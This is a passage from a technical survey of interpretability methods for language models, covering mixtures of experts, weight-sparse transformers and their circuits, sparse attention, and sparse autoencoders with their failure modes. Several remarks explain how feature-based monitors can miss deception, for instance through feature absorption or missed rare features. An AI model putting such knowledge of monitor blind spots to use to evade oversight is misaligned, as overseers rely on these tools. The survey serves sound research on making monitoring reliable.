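This is a more realistic demonstration than the toy networks of 2022, because the features came from training on text. But the smaller layer had fewer units than the original and also lacked its limit on activity. The ordinary model with 8,192 units scored only 0.667, so some of the mixing may come from removing the limit. Training a layer as wide as the original, but with no limit on activity, to copy the same outputs would separate the two causes.

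### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts offers width at a lower computational cost. It divides the feed-forward layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. The output is

*y* = Σ *ωⱼ* *Wⱼ* *zⱼ*,

where *zⱼ* is the list of activations in expert *j*, *Wⱼ* is its output table and *ωⱼ* is the router's weight, which is zero for every expert not selected. Yang and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as one very wide layer in which most units are zero. Unlike a top-K layer, it does not have to compute the units it leaves out.

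*MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of experts to 262,144 per layer. To save memory, it built each expert by combining one part from each of two sets of 512. Its best version with 4.1 billion parameters averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model with 3.8 billion. With five worked examples in the prompts, *MONET* averaged 55.0% and the ordinary model 56.7%.

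Using a large number of experts was not enough to make the units readable. Yang and colleagues compared several designs on chess, where the board position provides an objective list of features. In the table, coverage measures how well the best single unit detects each property of the position, averaged over properties. Reconstruction measures how well the units together recover the position. PEER is an earlier design with many one-unit experts, Switch is a standard mixture, and MoE-X is the researchers' own design.

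| Design | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, better version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU, PEER and Monet all scored below the ordinary model on both measures of readability. Yang and colleagues suspect that PEER's and Monet's experts cannot specialise independently because they share parts of the routing, but did not test this. Their own design uses ReLU inside each expert and a router that favours experts likely to have few active units. It improved reconstruction considerably but hardly changed coverage. In their separate experiment on activation limits, the sparsest setting was not always the most readable.

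On ordinary text, the small version of MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for Switch and 22.8 for GPT-2 (lower is better). The comparison with GPT-2 gives MoE-X an advantage because it used 180 million parameters per token, while GPT-2 used 124 million. At the larger size, MoE-X did slightly better than Switch, with a perplexity of 14.8 compared with 15.4.

Other studies find that routing helps. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that experts in image classifiers became steadily more specific to one class as their number rose from 32 to 1,024. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that in language models, a single unit inside an expert could often detect a concept almost as well as a group of units. Single units in ordinary models did much worse.

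### Giving each expert its own place to write

A standard mixture adds the selected experts' outputs together, so readable units inside the experts do not make the layer's output readable. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these designs, gives each expert its own coordinate of the output. The router selects 38 of the 768 experts in each layer. Each selected expert reads the token's whole vector and writes one number, so at most 38 of the 768 output coordinates receive a contribution.

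The researchers had a language model describe each coordinate and rate the description against new passages, all chosen for strong activation. They corrected for vague descriptions with

specificity = (*r* − *q*) / (1 − *q*),

where *r* is the rating for the coordinate's own description and *q* is the rating for a description borrowed from another coordinate.

| Design | Parameters | Loss | Specificity | After random rotation |
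|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture | 364 million | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| One coordinate per expert | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

For the first two designs, the output coordinates were no more readable than random directions. The standard mixture's descriptions fitted their own coordinates slightly better (0.630) than the new design's did (0.601). But they were so general that they also fitted other coordinates, with a borrowed rating of 0.495, compared with 0.162 for the new design.

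The new design has a slightly lower loss than the ordinary model with about the same computation per token, though it stores 2.6 times as many parameters. Its loss is about 0.2 higher than the standard mixture's. That gap is probably a fairer estimate of how much the separate coordinates raise the loss, although the standard mixture also has a third more parameters and uses 3% more computation. The readability scores come from one trained model of each design and again cover only strong activations.

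Mankash and colleagues also tested whether the model used the coordinates as their labels suggested. After "A right angle is 90", it predicted "degrees" with a probability of 0.715. Four of the active coordinates had labels related to numbers and measurement. Setting all four to zero reduced the score for "degrees" far more than removing random sets of four from the same layers, but the probability fell only to 0.670. The labelled coordinates therefore contributed to the prediction, but most of its probability remained without them.

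## Sparse weights and attention: leaving few connections

Limiting how many units are active does not limit how many connections each unit has. In Mankash and colleagues' design, every selected expert still reads the token's whole vector, so explaining why an expert is active means considering hundreds of weights. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. They released the work in November 2025 and published it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

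### Keeping the largest weights

Training starts with no limit on how many weights can be nonzero. At each step, AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, updates every weight, including those that are currently zero. The procedure then keeps the entries with the largest magnitudes in each weight table and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a table may keep two weights and the update produces 0.90, −0.60, 0.55 and 0.10. The procedure keeps the first two. The third starts the next step at zero and can return only if a single update makes its magnitude larger than that of one of the kept weights.

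The permitted number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises in proportion to 1/√*L*₀, where *L*₀ is the number of nonzero weights. When a thousandth of the weights remain nonzero, this factor is about 32 times its starting value. Without this increase, reducing the number of nonzero weights gradually brought no benefit.

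The limit discourages spreading a feature over several channels (the coordinates of a token's vector), because reading the feature then takes more weights. Ten units need ten weights to read a feature stored in one channel, but forty if it is spread over four.

Gao and colleagues also limit activations mildly, allowing a quarter to be nonzero. Each unit keeps at least four weights, which reduces the number of dead units. One dense table records how often each token follows each other token, so the sparse weights don't have to store those frequencies. The researchers also tried a soft constraint that penalizes a smooth estimate of the number of nonzero weights, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

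### The circuit that closes a string

To find the part of a sparse model that performs one task, Gao and colleagues attach a switch to every node. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + *c* × number of nodes kept,

where *c* is a chosen weight. An on-off switch has no useful slope, so the algorithm substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. For each model and task, the researchers ran 256 of these searches with different settings. The resulting circuits were far smaller than those they got by ranking nodes on their estimated effect.

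One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one unit is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another unit is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later layer uses attention to carry this information to the end of the string.

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. An attention head calculates a query *q* at the current token, and a key *k* and a value *v* at that token and each earlier one. Its output is an average of the values,

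Σ *aⱼvⱼ*, with *aⱼ* = exp(*q*·*kⱼ*) / Σ exp(*q*·*kₘ*),

so the head takes most of its output from tokens whose keys match the query. In this circuit, the unit that detects any quotation mark supplies the key, and the unit that distinguishes the two kinds supplies the value. The query at the last token is roughly constant.

Suppose, for illustration, that the query is 8 and the key is 1 at the quotation mark and 0 at 19 other tokens. The quotation mark gets a weight of *e*⁸/(*e*⁸ + 19), or about 0.99. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.99 or −0.99. The last connections turn this output into a preference for the matching mark.

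This account explains nearly all of how the network does the task, but not everything the units do. The two feed-forward units and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text. Gao and colleagues nevertheless think someone could have found this circuit by following connections, without knowing the task.

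The researchers are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand. The six channels that count nested brackets have 283 connections, and they left out other attention channels and feed-forward units that have 1,217 more. The circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string has seven channels with 100 connections.

### More zeros and more width

At equal pretraining loss, dense models, which have no limit on their number of nonzero weights, had circuits sixteen times as large as those in sparse models. The gap was similar whether the researchers required high or low accuracy on the task.

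Setting more weights to zero makes a model's circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the model more capable. For example, if 40,000 nonzero weights connect 1,000 channels to 1,000 units, each unit has 40 connections on average, compared with 10 if they connect 4,000 channels to 4,000 units. The nonzero weights can also go in more places in the wider model, so it can represent everything the narrower one can.

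Gao and colleagues also tested whether a reader could ignore the exact strength of a node's activation, by replacing each node in a circuit with a switch between two values. Models with more nonzero weights were generally easier to simplify in this way, the opposite of the result for circuit size, so a small circuit is only one aspect of readability. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

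### Why sparse training is expensive

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute partly because of the hardware. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Nonzero weights scattered through a table don't form solid blocks, so skipping the zeros means using the slower units. This was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

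Training also has to calculate updates for all the weights, because any weight set to zero might become nonzero again. Many units stop activating, which wastes some of the network's width. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could help considerably, but that weight-sparse models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency.

They also found it difficult to keep the model readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. In a summary of the work, Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone will train the most capable models this way. Their main goal is to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

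### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model could still be useful if it helped explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and feed-forward layer. One half of the bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, using a weight table followed by a limit on how many values stay nonzero. The other half, a single weight table, converts them back. Besides the usual language-modelling loss, training reduces three errors:

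1. the difference between each model's activations and the bridge's translation of the other's;
2. the difference between the dense model's predictions and those of a mixed run that begins in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one;
3. the same difference for a run that begins in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

The mixed runs matter because a translation can be accurate on average and still lose a small component that determines the next word. A four-layer model has four attention layers and four feed-forward layers, and each can come from either of the two models, so there are 256 possible combinations. Training covers only those that switch models once.

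These bridges carried the steering changes for quotation marks and colons into the dense model. This shows that the dense model contains directions that affect those predictions as expected, but it may not find the opening quotation mark in the same way as the sparse model. As further evidence of similarity, Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, but two models can make similar errors for different reasons. To save compute, the researchers suggest training bridged models only on narrow, important subjects such as deception or refusal.

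### Do the circuits match the model's own computation?

A pruned circuit can perform a task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense model, mostly held up. It held on two tasks involving pronouns, but for only two of the sparse models on the third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four problems when checking them against the unpruned models.

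The pruning algorithm found a circuit even for a nonsensical task. In the normal task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Leo smiled," and predicts "he". Drori changed the target to "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. A circuit of about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the normal task, reached a loss below 0.05, which means it typically gave the target word a probability of around 95%. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created the behaviour by removing some nodes and keeping others.

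Another circuit left out a step that the model performs, so someone reading it would not learn how the model locates the name. In the original model, an attention head attends from the end of the phrase to the name. The pruned version had no queries or keys, so the head averaged over all the tokens equally. It still worked because the remaining values were strong only at names.

Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names in the circuit. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original.

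The last problem was that pruned circuits could fail on new inputs. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could use the gender of the first person, which is correct, or the opposite of the second person's gender, which gives the same answers on these sentences. When both people had the same gender, the complete model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs met the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so pruning had isolated the wrong rule.

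Part of the explanation may be normalisation, which rescales the token's vector before the final prediction. Suppose 40 nodes each contribute 0.05 towards the right word, for a total of 2, and the whole vector has length 10. Their contribution is then 20% of the length. A circuit that keeps only ten of those nodes contributes 0.5, but if removing everything else shrinks the vector to length 1, that is 50% of the length. After rescaling, the circuit's signal is therefore stronger than the full model's. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

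These tests do not show that OpenAI's published circuits have the same faults. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori later wrote that using averages might have been more faithful, although the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Drori criticizes the pruning algorithm but draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising.

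Gao and colleagues had already conceded in their paper that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. This stricter test requires that a node's activation be interchangeable with any other activation that supposedly means the same thing, and that irrelevant nodes can take any value they have on ordinary text. Their circuits met the first condition only for some tasks, and in early experiments the second was much harder to meet than the test with averages. The researchers defend using averages by arguing that unrealistic activations should usually hurt performance, making a circuit look worse than it is.

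That expectation is reasonable for nodes removed at random, but pruning searches for the combination of removals that works best, so it can find the exceptions. The nonsense circuit demonstrates this for the case where removed nodes are set to zero. A stricter procedure would test each circuit against many sets of removals, so that the circuit could not depend on one convenient combination.

Tests on the complete model are more convincing. The bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted new mistakes by the unpruned model, which would be unlikely if pruning had created the circuit. Removing the circuits from otherwise intact models also badly hurt performance on the tasks. Drori's results are a good reason to ask for such evidence for every circuit, even a small and readable one.

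Comparisons between circuits have a similar weakness. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to predict steps of simple proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in the dense model with those in a model with 75% of its weights at zero. Many heads had equal scores. The two sets shared many heads when a fixed rule broke the ties, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, and sometimes close to chance.

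### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero and find the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions change most. They give those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify when the weight matters. One function, for example, checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

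To score a function, the researchers measure how much of the weight's effect returns when they restore the weight only where the function is true. With *L*₀ now standing for the normal loss, *L*₋ for the loss without the weight, and *L*f for the loss with this partial restoration,

recovery = 1 − (*L*f − *L*₀) / (*L*₋ − *L*₀).

They calculate the same quantity for restoring the weight only where the function is false, and call it the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it where the function is false lowers the loss only to 2.0095, the inverse is 0.05. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, here 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions.

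The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

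The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the column for one new sample. Changing the language model shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

The difference between sparse and dense models is large, but part of it may arise because the effect of a single weight is harder to measure in a dense model. Dense models spread their computation over far more weights, so removing one has a smaller effect. About half of the variation in scores among Pythia's weights was noise from the choice of text, compared with 10–15% in the sparse models. The dense models also did worse among weights with effects of similar size, so effect size explains at most part of the difference.

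Most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation, but they count weights that are zero as explained. If 99% of weights are zero and 15% of the rest have an explanation, 99.15% of all weights count as explained, and nonzero weights contribute only 0.15 percentage points of that total.

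The successful functions are also simple. Most check the current token, and some check a neighbouring one. In the code model, one unit that detects numbers has nine input weights, several of which matter for numbers of a particular length. None of the functions could track a condition such as being inside an open string, so the method would miss a weight that depends on such a condition. A function also shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

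### Sparse attention at a fixed loss

Researchers can also make a finished model's attention sparse by training it further. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduce the number of links, the pairs of tokens between which an attention head passes information. In ordinary attention, every weight *aⱼ* is above zero, so every link passes something. The researchers multiply each weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1. During training, the gate between tokens *i* and *j* is open with probability

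σ(*qᵢ*·*kⱼ*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*qᵢ*·*kⱼ*)).

Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of links. Training minimises that number on the condition that the language-modelling loss stays at or below a target τ. It does so by adjusting the network to reduce

expected links + λ(loss − τ),

while raising λ whenever the loss is above the target and lowering it whenever the loss is below. The designer therefore chooses the acceptable loss, and the algorithm finds the balance. This is the remedy that Ramirez and colleagues recommend for penalties whose weight is hard to choose.

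| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Links kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses. Their loss is therefore slightly higher than before, which for OLMo means about 4% higher perplexity. On a 64-token text, a GPT-2 attention head keeps fewer than ten links on average. Training took 7 days on one H100 chip for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo, which is modest compared with the compute needed to train a sparse model from scratch. In a preliminary test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model with about 0.4% of its links found hidden facts as reliably as a dense version.

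Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of attention heads that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, while the original needed 61. Across all the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than those of the original models.

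The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in links. The sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer links in total, so its circuits would have fewer links even if they were no better organised. Zhang found the same problem with counting weights in pruned networks. For each model, the researchers also reported results from whichever method of disabling components gave the smaller circuit, and Drori's experience suggests caution about that choice.

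Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another. Draye and colleagues traced these effects using features from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate feed-forward layers using sparse features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the influence of features related to "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Calculating a graph of these influences took minutes instead of hours.

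However, the method does not explain the original model. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after the extra training. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they wanted the model to reorganise its computation. The mismatch matters less than it does for weight-sparse models, because the new model performs nearly as well as the original and people could use it instead. But sparse attention shows only where information goes, and the feed-forward units can remain as polysemantic as before.

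### Cheaper ways to get sparse connections

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained model and replaces a weight table *W* with the product of two sparse tables, *A* and *B*. This creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs through *A* and write to a few outputs through *B*. The method chooses the nonzero entries to reproduce the original layer's output on a small sample of text.

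They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward weight matrices in GPT-2 this way and compared the result to a sparse-weight model trained from scratch. Both models had about 27 million nonzero weights in these matrices.

| Model | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse tables only | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse tables, then further training | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

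The further training changed the values of the nonzero entries but not their positions. It matched sparse training from scratch with less than 1% of the tokens, not counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Circuits from the two models were of similar quality on two of the four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch hardly hurt its performance, or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary. The decomposed model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks.

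This constraint is much milder than OpenAI's. It leaves about 32% as many nonzero weights as the original tables had, compared with 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the comparison does not show that decomposition can produce circuits as simple as the string-closing one. The intermediate units also aren't always readable. Of six important units in a circuit for comparing numbers, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each unit has a single meaning. They have applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but only to one table at a time.

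Limiting activations also takes less compute than limiting weights. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training its activation-sparse design takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense 1.3-billion-parameter model of similar ability. The design needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss that the dense model reached with 3 billion. It saves memory by calculating each feature's direction from its index number instead of storing it, but it leaves the connections between layers dense.

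## Dictionary learning: extracting sparse features from a trained network

Unlike the constraints described so far, dictionary learning doesn't change the network that people want to read. Researchers record the activations of a trained network, then train a second network to describe them using a few active units from a very long list. The sparsity constraint applies only to the second network. If the original network stores its features in superposition, someone with the full list of feature directions (the dictionary) could work out which ones were present.

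### The sparse autoencoder

The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form as

*z* = ReLU(*W*enc(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*dec *z* + *b*,

where *b* and *c* are learned offsets. Each entry of *z* is a dictionary unit, and the matching column of *W*dec is that unit's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty:

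|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *zᵢ*.

The earlier layer stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the autoencoder has found these directions, uses them in both its encoder and decoder, and has offsets of zero.

| Features present | Activation vector *x* | Dictionary units *z* | Reconstruction *x̂* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
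| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

The layer's first unit responds to all three features, but each feature has its own dictionary unit. When two features are present, the two corresponding units activate at half strength, and the reconstruction is only half as long as the original.

The L1 penalty adds an error of its own. If feature 1 is present alone and its unit has activation *a*, the loss is (1 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is lowest at *a* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, training therefore favours an activation of 0.9 over the correct value of 1. A top-K autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *K* largest activations:

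*z* = TopK(*W*enc(*x* − *b*)).

Gao and colleagues found that this gave better reconstructions for the same number of active units. Without countermeasures, as many as 90% of a dictionary's units were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating. The team reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million units by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead units to reconstruct what the others missed.

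### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what is in a layer's output but not how the layer computed it. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* points out that each autoencoder feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing a feature back through a feed-forward layer can therefore produce an unmanageably large circuit.

A transcoder imitates the layer instead. It receives the layer's input *x* and learns to predict the layer's output *y*:

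*z* = σ(*W*in *x* + *b*in)

*ŷ* = *W*out *z* + *b*out,

where σ is a ReLU or a top-K function and training keeps *z* sparse. Each transcoder unit has one input direction and one output direction. Apart from any rescaling between layers, the direct effect of an earlier unit on a later one is the earlier unit's activation multiplied by the dot product of its output direction with the later unit's input direction. If the dot product is 0.5 and the activation is 2, the earlier unit adds 1 to the later unit's input. The dot product is the same for every text, so only the activation has to be looked up again. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

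### What the reconstruction leaves out

Training a dictionary does not affect the original network's performance. Performance drops when researchers replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and run the rest of the network on it, which they do to measure how much of the network's behaviour the dictionary accounts for.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues did this for one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4, using the dictionary of 16 million units. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. On a more common measure, the same dictionary looked nearly perfect, with a score of 98.2%. That measure is

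(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss),

where "with zeros" means that every activation in the layer is zero. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

The usual measure of reconstruction, the share of variance explained, can also hide large errors. In the middle layers of many language models, a few enormous activations make a single direction account for most of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for about 99.9%. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary for this model with four times as many units as the layer had dimensions. It explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the reconstructions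 damaged the models' predictions up to 44% less.

Squared error also treats all directions alike, although the next word may depend on a small component. End-to-end training addresses this by minimising

KL(*ŷ*, *y*),

a measure of how far the next-token probabilities with the reconstruction, *ŷ*, are from the original ones, *y*. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this formula. Training this way throughout takes much more compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that it was enough to add the output loss for the last 25 million tokens, which reduced the rise in loss by 20–50%. Other measures of the dictionaries' quality improved in some cases and worsened in others. One possible reason is that the output loss accepts any reconstruction that leads to the right words, even if it does so differently from the original activations.

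Researchers can also add the missing part, *x* − *x̂*, back to the reconstruction. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the added part remains unexplained, much like the residual in Steerling.

### Splitting and absorption

Sparsity can distort the features a dictionary finds. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every token. In one dictionary, the feature "starts with L" had split into one unit for lowercase and one for uppercase. Such feature splitting does little harm if a reader can find all the units. But a dictionary might have separate units for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general, even if the network uses the general feature.

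Feature absorption is more misleading. In a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B, one unit is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A unit for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main unit's. Because the "short" unit is about five times as active, it contributes about as much "starts with S" as the main unit does on other tokens. Ablating the "short" unit strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

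The sparsity constraint encourages a general unit to stay inactive when a more specific unit can represent both features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions *s* and *t*, both of length 1 and at right angles, so the vector for the word "short" is *s* + *t*. If each direction has its own unit, both units must have an activation of 1, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single unit pointing along *s* + *t* reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the "starts with S" unit can stay inactive on that word without making the reconstruction less accurate.

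Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because a unit that seemed to detect deception might be inactive on a kind of deception that had its own unit, and the examples that activated the first unit most would not reveal the gap.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reduced the problem by nesting dictionaries inside one another. In its autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 units must reconstruct the activations by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors at all these sizes. In the example, a small dictionary has a unit for "starts with S" but no room for one for "short".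 Its squared error on that word is 1 if the "starts with S" unit is active and 2 if it is not, so that unit has to be active.

The table compares nested and standard dictionaries with an average of 40 active units per token.

| Measure | Standard | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Units needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Relative training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

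Nesting nearly eliminated absorption in this test, with a small loss of reconstruction quality. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs. This instability is common. Even after Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, only 44–68% of the units in their unnested dictionaries had a close match in a dictionary trained from a different random start.

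### Choosing how many units are active

The researcher chooses the number of active units, and a wrong choice can spoil the features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data in which the right number was 11. An autoencoder with 11 active units learned the true features exactly. With 18, it mixed some features together but still got many right. With 5, every unit was affected, because the autoencoder merged parts of features that tend to occur together. For a real language model, nobody knows the right number. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found that sparser dictionaries missed many tokens with the right letter, while denser ones were active on many tokens with the wrong letter.

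A sparse autoencoder may fail to recover the true features even when it has the right number of units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder task with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features present at once. They gave every autoencoder the correct number of units and active units. When all the features were equally common, a top-K autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. Three other designs, including the nested one, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

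Korznikov and colleagues then varied how often the features occurred, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. The top-K autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's features, especially the rare ones, which may include those that matter most for oversight.

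### High scores for random networks

The readable features in a dictionary may reflect the text more than what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the automated interpretation scores were close to those for the trained network, but the gap was wider for the smallest models.

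A random network still gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so an autoencoder can find units for single words, and a description such as "the word *river*" predicts their activity well. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector instead, the interpretation scores fell almost to chance. They also found that the random networks' features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while the trained network's features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference, so also reporting how closely features are tied to particular tokens would make it easier to tell which features the network had learned.

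Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In others, they froze the encoder or decoder at its random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretation, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the model's behaviour.

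The restricted autoencoders could still learn a good deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and an autoencoder with a fixed decoder can still learn when to activate each unit. Much of what the restricted versions can learn evidently improves scores on standard tests, so those tests cannot establish that a dictionary has found the right directions.

### Comparisons with simple probes

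If dictionary units correspond to real concepts, they should help detect those concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. It compared probes trained on dictionary units with probes trained directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations.

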